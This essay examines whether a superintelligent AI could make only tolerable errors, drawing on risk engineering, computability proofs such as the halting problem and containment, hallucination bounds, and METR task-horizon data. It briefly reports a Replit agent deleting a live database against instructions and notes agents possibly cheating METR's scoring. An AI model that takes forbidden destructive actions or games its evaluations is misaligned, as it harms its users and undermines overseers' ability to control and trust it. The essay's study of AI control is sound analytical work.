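# Error tolerance in superintelligent systems: can a machine make only tolerable mistakes?

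## What counts as a tolerable error

Error tolerance is a system's ability to keep doing acceptable work when some of its parts or steps go wrong. Engineers who design aircraft, reactors and chemical plants expect some errors to remain. They decide how many errors people should have to tolerate and how severe those errors can be, then design to that limit. The same problem arises for artificial intelligence (AI), especially for superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Such a system would presumably still make some mistakes. To judge whether anyone could build one whose mistakes are few and mild enough to accept, we first need to define what "accept" means.

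Much of the worry concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions with little or no human help. A chatbot's user has a chance to notice a wrong answer, whereas an agent acts on it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that modify code and manage databases, and cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The assistant lacked reliability rather than capability. Capability is what a system can achieve at least some of the time, while reliability is how consistently and predictably it does what it is capable of, with limited harm when it fails.

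### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is the cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service.

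Suppose a programmer types a wrong exchange rate into a payment program. That is a fault, and it can lie dormant for months until a customer pays in that currency and the program computes a wrong sum, which is an error. The program fails if it then sends out the wrong sum. Many errors never cause a failure, either because the designers built in a safeguard, such as a later check that rejects the sum, or because the program happens never to use the wrong value.

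Avižienis and colleagues use "error" only for what goes on inside the machine. A wider sense is more useful for AI, since outsiders can judge what an agent does more easily than they can read its internal state. In this sense, an error is any output or action that departs from what was correct or intended, and a failure is an error that reaches the outside world and spoils the task or does harm. The definition includes "or intended" because, as Avižienis and colleagues point out, a system can comply with a written specification that is itself wrong and do something its users find unacceptable, and people may discover this only from the consequences.

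Failures also differ in severity, the amount of harm each one does, which has to be measured separately from their frequency. Avižienis and colleagues define two ends of the scale. A minor failure does harm roughly equal to the benefit of correct service. A catastrophic failure does orders of magnitude more harm, or harm too great to compare with that benefit. They call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, and they define dependability as the ability to avoid failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". A tolerable error is therefore one whose rate and severity together stay within a limit set in advance, since people who choose the limit afterwards can adjust it to fit whatever happened.

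### Rate times severity

The common way to put rate and severity together is to multiply them. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, gives the usual formula: risk is the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences. Where a system can fail in several ways, the products add up:

risk = (rate₁ × severity₁) + (rate₂ × severity₂) + … + (rateₙ × severityₙ)

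If a fleet of AI agents takes a billion actions a day and gets 99.9999% of them right, it makes 1,000 errors a day. If we assume for simplicity that nothing catches these errors and that an ordinary error costs €1 to fix, the fleet loses €1,000 a day, which its owner would hardly notice.

Now suppose that one error in a thousand is grave and does €10 million of damage. The fleet then commits one grave error every day, and the cost of the ordinary errors is negligible by comparison. If only one error in a million is grave, the fleet commits one every 1,000 days. That still averages €10,000 a day, ten times the cost of all the ordinary errors together. The accuracy is 99.9999% in every case, so a buyer who knew only that figure could not tell whether the fleet was harmless or ruinous.

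Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a founding paper of the field, call defining risk as probability times consequence misleading, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. (Rabanser and colleagues still credit the product to them.) An average loss of €10,000 a day could come from 10,000 errors of €1 each, which a business can book as overhead, or from one €10 million error every 1,000 days, the first of which might bankrupt the business.

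Kaplan and Garrick propose listing scenarios and recording what can happen in each, how likely it is and what damage would follow. The analyst then sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up the probabilities, starting from the worst. This produces a curve showing, for every level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. They treat the whole curve as the risk, and its average discards most of the information. The average is still useful for comparing designs whose worst failures are alike. Rabanser and colleagues face the same problem when they score AI agents. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophe in the other 1% would still average well.

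### How other fields set limits

Aviation has the best-known numerical limits on failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives guidance to makers of large aircraft, sets a lower allowed probability for more severe failures.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
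| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

The last figure rests on a rough estimate and an assumption. In the 1960s the British aviation authority, while certifying Concorde, put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that roughly a tenth of such accidents came from the aircraft's systems, which left one in ten million hours for all catastrophic system failures together. Checking every hazard against this combined limit proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred such ways to fail and gave each an equal share, one in a billion. The figure therefore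 applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA adds that the numbers are not accident-rate goals, and that a low calculated probability is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. A separate design rule requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe.

This figure is less useful to AI developers than it may appear. How often errors happen depends on the number of actions as well as the error rate. In the fleet where a thousandth of all errors are grave, the chance of a grave error is one in a billion per action, numerically the same as the aviation figure, but one still happens every day. The FAA also applies its probabilities only to hazards that engineers can control statistically. It does not consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors, and for complex software it relies on a disciplined process of checking requirements,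 design and code. An agent's mistake of judgement seems more like a pilot's error than the failure of a worn pump, so the aviation figure leaves out the kind of error that matters most here.

Industrial plants use safety integrity levels, which grade protective functions, such as an emergency shut-off, by how rarely they may fail dangerously. The international standard IEC 61508 has four levels. At level 4, the strictest, a function that operates only on demand must fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000; Rabanser and colleagues cite one in 100,000, the lower limit of the same band. The grade covers only the safeguard's reliability, so a risk calculation must separately include how often the plant needs the safeguard and what happens when it fails.

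*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, divides risks into three regions according to a person's yearly chance of death. A risk is normally unacceptable, whatever its benefits, if that chance is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable only if the operator keeps them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding precautions until the cost of more would be out of proportion to the safety gained.

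HSE says these limits "rarely bite" in practice. British construction workers faced a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000, far below the limit. HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 per year. If each grave error by the imaginary fleet killed 50 people, even one error every 1,000 days would exceed that limit some 1,800 times over. HSE meant the criterion for major industrial sites and warns against applying it to very different hazards, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

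A limit can also be too strict. Avižienis and colleagues describe a planned replacement for the US air traffic control system, whose first specification allowed three seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes. The original project had by then failed in development, wasting $1.5 billion.

### Who sets the limit and who bears the harm

These numbers depend on value judgements as well as engineering. HSE describes its boundaries as the outcome of "much deliberation and negotiation" that reflects what the parties value. The 50-death criterion comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from these installations just tolerable after improvements and a debate in Parliament. The wider policy came from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE quotes the inquiry's head, Sir Frank Layfield,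 who wrote in 1986 that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

People still disagree about who should decide what risk is tolerable. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a British review of nuclear rules, recommends that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard. In the UK Government's response, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), ministers promised an expert panel on how to interpret the framework. In the United States, McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants to drop the duty to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" while leaving the maximum doses unchanged. This would change what counts as good enough below those maximums.

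Kaplan and Garrick write that no risk is acceptable in isolation. A rational person takes one on only for the benefits that come with it, and only if no other option offers a better mix of cost, benefit and risk. This reasoning works well when the same person gets the benefit and bears the risk, but often they are different people. The accident-prevention charity RoSPA notes that people whose activities endanger others may think their own precautions adequate, while those in danger disagree, particularly if they gain nothing. The owner of the imaginary fleet earns money on a billion actions a day, but the grave error may harm someone who has never used an AI agent. HSE's fixed ceiling on individual risk exists to prevent a large benefit to some people from justifying an unlimited risk to others.

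### Rare enough, and bearable at worst

Whether a machine's errors are tolerable depends on both whether they are rare enough and whether the worst of them is bearable, and a good answer to one question does not settle the other.

HSE treats a one-in-a-million chance of death per year as broadly acceptable. If each of the world's roughly eight billion people faced that risk, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. That could mean 8,000 separate accidents every year, or a one-in-a-million chance each year that everybody dies together. Each person faces the same odds in both cases, but hardly anyone would regard the cases as equal. HSE likewise believes society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood". Aviation's ban on single failures that cause catastrophe has a similar effect, since a low probability does not normally exempt a failure from the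 ban.

The worst case matters more for superintelligence than for any of these industries. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argue that a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery, so its safeguards would have to work every time. They think this is impossible. Their evidence is a list of failures by much weaker systems, from a false alarm of nuclear attack to an abusive chatbot. The list shows that AI systems fail, but not how often, because it leaves out the times they worked. It also cannot show how bad the failures of a far more capable system would be. If the worst failure turned out to be survivable, the safeguards would not have to be perfect, and an ordinary limit on the rate and severity of errors would be enough.

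No superintelligence exists to test, so there is no direct evidence to settle whether one can make only tolerable mistakes. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker doubt that one could be tested like ordinary software even if it existed. Software companies release nearly finished programs to advanced users and fix the problems they report. This method works only if people can still make repairs after the first serious problem.

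The usual remedy for unforeseen dangers doesn't help much either. Kaplan and Garrick add a category to their list for all the scenarios nobody has thought of. They estimate its frequency using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and their evidence is the years in which nothing of the kind has happened. A type of reactor with a long record has many such years, but a superintelligence has none, so the analyst's initial estimate stays unchanged.

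That leaves indirect evidence, which HSE also uses for new hazards when they resemble known ones. Mathematical proofs cover any system that meets their assumptions, however capable, though a real machine may not meet them. Engineering practice is based on machines whose failures engineers can mostly list in advance. Current AI models may share methods with a future superintelligence but fall short of its abilities. A few narrow systems outplay the best humans at a single task. The Go program that beat a world champion in 2016 lost one game to him, which is evidence that superhuman systems make errors. But because the loss harmed nobody, it is almost no evidence of how severe those errors could be outside a board game.

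## What the impossibility proofs rule out

Several mathematical proofs seem to show that no machine, however capable, can avoid all errors. Alan Turing expressed this idea as early as February 1947, when he said in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

Turing had in mind Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem, which applies to any consistent list of axioms that is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic and that a machine could write out. Gödel showed that such axioms can neither prove nor refute some statements about numbers. Some people concluded that a machine, which follows fixed rules, could never match a human mathematician. Turing replied that the theorem only limits a machine that must never be wrong, because such a machine will sometimes have to stay silent. Human mathematicians make mistakes when they try out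 new methods, and their colleagues give them another chance. Turing wanted machines to get the same fair play, and added that the theorem sets no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers a program that receives mathematical statements and must reply "yes" if the axioms prove the statement and "no" if they refute it. If they do neither, it may give any answer or abstain by replying "I don't know." Imamura shows that no program can meet these requirements and always finish. A program that always finishes will either get some answers wrong or abstain on some questions that the axioms settle. A program could instead search through every possible proof until it found one that proved or refuted the statement, but it would search forever on a statement that the axioms don't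 settle.

This limit does not apply to simpler branches of mathematics. Imamura gives the example of arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where an algorithm can correctly determine whether any statement is true. The algorithm's running time grows so steeply with the length of the statement that long statements are impractical to check.

### Why no program can check every program

Turing's own theorem, from the 1930s, is that no checker can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, P. P would take the text of any program and run the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. P would then do the opposite, looping forever if the checker's answer was "stops" and stopping if it was "runs forever".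 If P were given its own text, either answer from the checker would be wrong, so no such checker can exist. Determining whether a program will stop is called the halting problem, and computer scientists call a problem undecidable if no program can solve every case of it.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply the result to AI safety. They imagine a checker that takes any program, together with data on the state of the world, and reports whether running the program would harm humans. Their proof that it cannot exist goes as follows:

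1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever stops, does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise does not.
4. Anyone with a working harm checker could therefore run it on HaltHarm and learn whether T stops.
5. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could simulate any other program and could carry out at least one harmful action. They argue that nobody could then contain it in the strict sense of stopping it whenever it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends the result from harm to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No checker can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

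### Every program, or this one

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that works on all programs. Particular programs may still be checkable. If T is a single line of code that stops at once, anybody can see that HaltHarm is dangerous. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) accepts this point, although he believes that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs, and that people can verify a tic-tac-toe program from its source code.

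Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers to show how hard the problem is, but the example now also shows that particular cases of an undecidable problem can be solved. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the best known program with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others of that size were still unresolved. People believed those programs ran forever but had no proof. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining five-state programs with a computer-checked proof, confirming that the best known program was the busy beaver of that size.

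A checker can also be cautious, much as a system can abstain from answering a question. Alfonseca and colleagues require their checker to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety, and blocks everything else, will reject some harmless programs but never approve a harmful one, provided that the proofs establish the right property.

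Alfonseca and colleagues know that engineers verify restricted kinds of software, for instance in train scheduling. They argue that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless, since people would want it to work on epidemics and poverty with the whole state of the world as its input. They may be right. They also assume, for the sake of argument, that someone has defined "harm" in a programming language, which nobody knows how to do. Both points raise doubts about how much useful work a checkable machine could do, but the halting problem has no bearing on that.

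Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people already run billions of programs on connected machines without any formal guarantee of safety. Nobody has proved that opening a phone app will not set off a chain of events that ends in the launch of nuclear missiles, yet people use their phones every day without this happening. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this practical safety would extend to a superintelligence, but they admit that the question cannot be answered with computability theory. Their theorem applies equally to a phone app and a superintelligence, so any reason to fear one more than the other must rest on something other than the theorem.

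### From uncertain to unsafe

Yampolskiy tries to supply that reason by arguing that people can never be completely certain of controlling a superintelligence. He says the best they can hope for is a "probabilistically safe" system, and that this is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. He supports the argument with short proofs, results from a dozen other fields and his own estimates, and these vary widely in strength.

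One of the proofs is a paradox about a machine that is given the order "Disobey!" If the machine obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. The proof correctly concludes that no machine can follow every possible order. But a machine that replied "I can't carry out that order" would hurt nobody, so by the standard of tolerable error, the severity of its error would be about zero.

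Yampolskiy also offers a proof that no person can predict all the decisions of a superintelligence. A person who could do so, he reasons, could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. At most, this rules out predicting every decision. A beginner cannot foresee the moves of a strong chess program but can safely predict that they will be legal and that the program will win. Safety depends on broader predictions like these, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction remains possible.

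Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program is safe, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, and he addresses that possibility with guesswork rather than proof. He agrees that designers could in theory build a particular AI with the safety properties they want, but he doubts that they will. More than 10,000 people may attend a leading machine learning conference, and perhaps 100 of them go to its safety workshop, which suggests to him that about 1% of researchers care mainly about safety. Even if these researchers are ten times as productive as the rest, he gives them at most a 9% chance of building the first general AI, which leaves a 91% chance of "having to deal with an arbitrary AI".

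Conference attendance is weak evidence for such a number. The inference that systems not built by safety specialists are "arbitrary" is even weaker, because ordinary developers also test their systems and discard the ones that misbehave. A better reason for Yampolskiy's worry than his arithmetic is that developers train today's models instead of writing them line by line, so nobody can read through one as they could a tic-tac-toe program.

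The claim that safety can only be probabilistic is hard to dispute. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives an example. An engineer might prove from a circuit diagram that a program cannot alter a certain memory cell, but the proof assumes ideal transistors. On real chips, an attacker can rapidly change the cells on either side until electromagnetic interference flips the protected one.

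Impossibility theorems don't settle whether probabilistic safety is enough, because they don't measure how large the danger is. Safety is probabilistic whether the chance of extinction is one in ten or one in a trillion, and Yampolskiy treats the two alike because he believes humanity would get only one attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares are at least as alarmed as he is, since they expect a superintelligence built with present knowledge to kill everyone. But they don't ask for proof of safety, which they consider unattainable, and they approve of society taking justified risks. They object to building superintelligence because they believe the danger is enormous.

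*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers some help in separating the parts of Yampolskiy's case. It uses a group of language models to break arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and label each premise by type. On the podcast, Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. It is a fact that physics forbids such machines, but the paper classes the comparison itself as a definition. It classes his expectation that AI will keep improving and eventually modify itself as a forecast. It classes as a causal belief his claim that lasting safety amounts to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more.

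That last premise is stricter than safety requires. Many bugs are never triggered or are caught by a safeguard, so a system only has to be free of bugs that lead to catastrophe, which is still hard to achieve but less so. Koçak and colleagues do not judge whether any of the premises are true. When they compared Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, they found both regard extinction as unacceptable. The two disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

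### Must language models make things up?

A more recent group of proofs concerns language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. These models sometimes "hallucinate", or state plausible falsehoods. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that every such model must hallucinate if people use it as a general problem solver.

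The proof resembles Turing's. We can number all the models in a list, counting each stage of a model's training separately, and number all the possible questions. We can then write an answer key in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's reply, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's reply, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. We can also write the key so that the right answer to question 10 differs from the replies of all the first ten models, and likewise for every other question. Model 10 is then wrong on question 10 and every question after it, so each model makes infinitely many errors.

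The result holds for any architecture and any amount of training data, and would cover a superintelligence trained in the same way. But the proof defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models' answers, and nothing suggests that questions about medicine or bridges have correct answers of that kind. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not explain errors on problems a model is capable of solving. They also write that it does not apply to models that get information about the truth from other sources, such as a database or a calculator.

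A model can make infinitely many errors and still err very rarely. Suppose that people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that fails on every question from number 21 onwards makes infinitely many errors, but users would see one only about once in a million questions. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that a suitable algorithm can push the probability of a false answer as close to zero as anyone likes, even if the model still fails on infinitely many questions. The algorithm needs enough correct training examples, drawn from the same mix of questions that users will ask.

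The algorithm in Suzuki and colleagues' proof memorizes the training examples, and the number it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of just 20 characters. They use this algorithm only to show that when a real model hallucinates too often, the cause is its data or its algorithm rather than logical necessity, and they succeed. But their guarantee covers only the rate of errors, not how much harm the rare false answer does, and it no longer holds if people start asking different questions.

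### The bounds that give a number

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derive a minimum rate of hallucination that holds under certain conditions. It concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as that a woman called Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Many such facts will be missing from the training text. According to a statistical rule that goes back to Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, the share of newly encountered facts that are missing from the training text is about equal to the share of facts in the text that occur exactly once.

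A model that predicts text well must assign some probability to these missing facts. Because it cannot distinguish them from the far more numerous false sentences that sound just as plausible, most of that probability goes to falsehoods when it generates text. If half the facts about people's lunches occur only once in the training data, the model will invent about half the lunches it describes. Kalai and Vempala expect this even of an ideal superintelligent model if its goal is to predict text. They find no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear many times, or on systematic facts such as 572 being less than 120,523.

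Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to errors in general. They imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid and half are false ones picked at random, and the task is to tell which is which. Any language model can sit this test. It counts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above a certain threshold, namely one divided by the number of possible false statements. For a model fresh from its first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text, they prove that

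error rate ≥ (2 × misclassification rate) − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of its test answers that are wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

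The proof covers both ways of failing the test. A false statement passes as valid only if the model gives it more than the threshold probability, so the model must generate such statements at least as often as a random draw would pick them. A valid statement is rejected if the model gives it too little probability. But a calibrated model puts as much probability below the threshold as the training text does, so if the valid statements below the threshold receive little of it, false ones must receive the rest. Both kinds of mistake therefore lead the model to generate false statements. The factor of two arises because each half of the test counts for half of the score.

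A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If a perfectly calibrated model misjudges 10% of the statements in the test, at least 19.5% of its replies about birthdays will be false. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

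A better model can avoid some errors. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. But reasoning cannot produce a stranger's birthday. It probably cannot decrypt a message without the key either, if the cipher is as strong as cryptographers believe. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a superhuman AI cannot break the laws of computational complexity.

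### A machine that may say "I don't know"

All of these minimum rates disappear if the machine can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never outputs a falsehood. This doesn't violate their bound, because the program doesn't imitate the training text and so has a very large δ. It is badly calibrated in this special sense, but that doesn't make it overconfident. Calibration usually means that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and a machine that replies "I don't know" when it lacks an answer can be well calibrated in that sense.

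Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for models straight from their first stage of training. Developers could train models out of hallucinating after that stage, and Kalai and colleagues attribute the problem's persistence partly to how the field scores models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits when it doesn't know. They propose telling the model in advance that, for example, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine. Guessing then raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 90% sure.

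Abstaining makes an agent less useful, and an agent that stops halfway through a task can do harm by stopping. Under Imamura's theorem, in rich enough areas of mathematics, a machine that always replies and is never wrong must decline some questions that have a provable answer. No machine, however intelligent, can answer everything and never err. The proofs do allow a machine with a very low error rate on a bounded set of tasks, and a pocket calculator already comes close to this for sums. They don't show that anyone can build such a machine for as broad a range of work as people would want from a superintelligence.

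## How small error rates add up over long tasks

A pocket calculator is nearly perfect partly because each sum is short. An agent that writes a large program may take thousands of steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If every step succeeds with probability p and the task needs all n steps to succeed, then

chance of success = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, a 37% chance of completing 100 and almost no chance of completing 1,000. With 99.9% accuracy per step, its chance falls to 50% at 693 steps, and with 99.99% accuracy, at 6,931 steps. To finish a 1,000-step task 99% of the time, it must average no more than about one error per 100,000 steps.

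The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Real agents don't fit either assumption exactly.

Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one run out of 100 and then gets every step wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 99 runs. Its average error rate is 1% per step, yet it completes 99% of its tasks, however long they are. The more the errors cluster in the same runs, the more runs have none, so the formula underestimates the success rate on long tasks. But it overestimates the success rate if the error rate climbs during a run, for example because the agent loses track of its earlier work.

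The ability to recover from errors changes this calculation even more. If the agent notices a wrong step and repairs it in time, the mistake adds some work but doesn't make the whole task fail.

### Measuring tasks in human time

The number of steps is an awkward measure of a task's length, because one agent may write in a single step what another writes in 20. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures length by how long the task takes a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Human reviewers examine runs in which the agent may have cheated the scoring.

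METR fits a curve to these results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give its formula, in which p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The number α is higher for a more capable agent, and β determines how sharply success falls each time the task length doubles. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the human. METR counts only coherent tasks, so 1,000 separate one-hour problems do not make a 1,000-hour task.

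The horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In early 2026 METR, where Cotra works, estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks, leaving few long ones to test it. By May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

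Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week. The length of task that models can complete now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, although they still do worse than people on tasks that need judgement.

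The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. Most human completion times in the new set of tasks are estimates, and even in the older set of 228 tasks, METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, took account of this uncertainty, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92.

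Horizons are also much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the investor Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. He gets the METR-based estimates by converting scores on another capability index into METR horizons, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

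### A half-life for agents

Working out how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time requires knowing its hazard rate, not just its 50% time horizon. The hazard rate is the chance that the agent fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that this rate is roughly constant. The agent would then have about the same chance of failing in each further minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life.

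Ord's model is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The model also gives the horizon for any other success rate:

horizon at success rate q = 50% horizon × ln(q) ÷ ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is then about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, METR measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio is about 1/4 rather than the predicted 1/3, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. He thought his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, while using one adjustable number instead of two.

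The humans in METR's data did not fit a constant hazard rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours, where a constant hazard would give a much lower success rate. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also suggested that the pattern may appear only because the data combined people of different ability. The weaker people fail early, so most of those who succeed at the long tasks are stronger.

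### When the hazard falls

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The reason was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had refitted METR's data in January with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things survive. Under this distribution, the chance of getting through a task of length t without failing is

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

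The number λ sets the timescale and is the value of t at which the chance of success is about 37%. The number k describes how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's half-life. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does in a machine that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

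Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. The values clustered around 0.6, which means the hazard ten hours into a task is about 60% lower than after one hour. They hardly changed as models improved, while λ grew enormously. For humans, k was about 0.37.

A lower k helps on long tasks but hurts on short ones, if the 50% horizon stays the same. The general formula for other horizons is the one for constant hazard with the ratio of logarithms raised to the power 1/k. For an agent or person with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, it gives these results:

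| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 90% horizon | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on a 100-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

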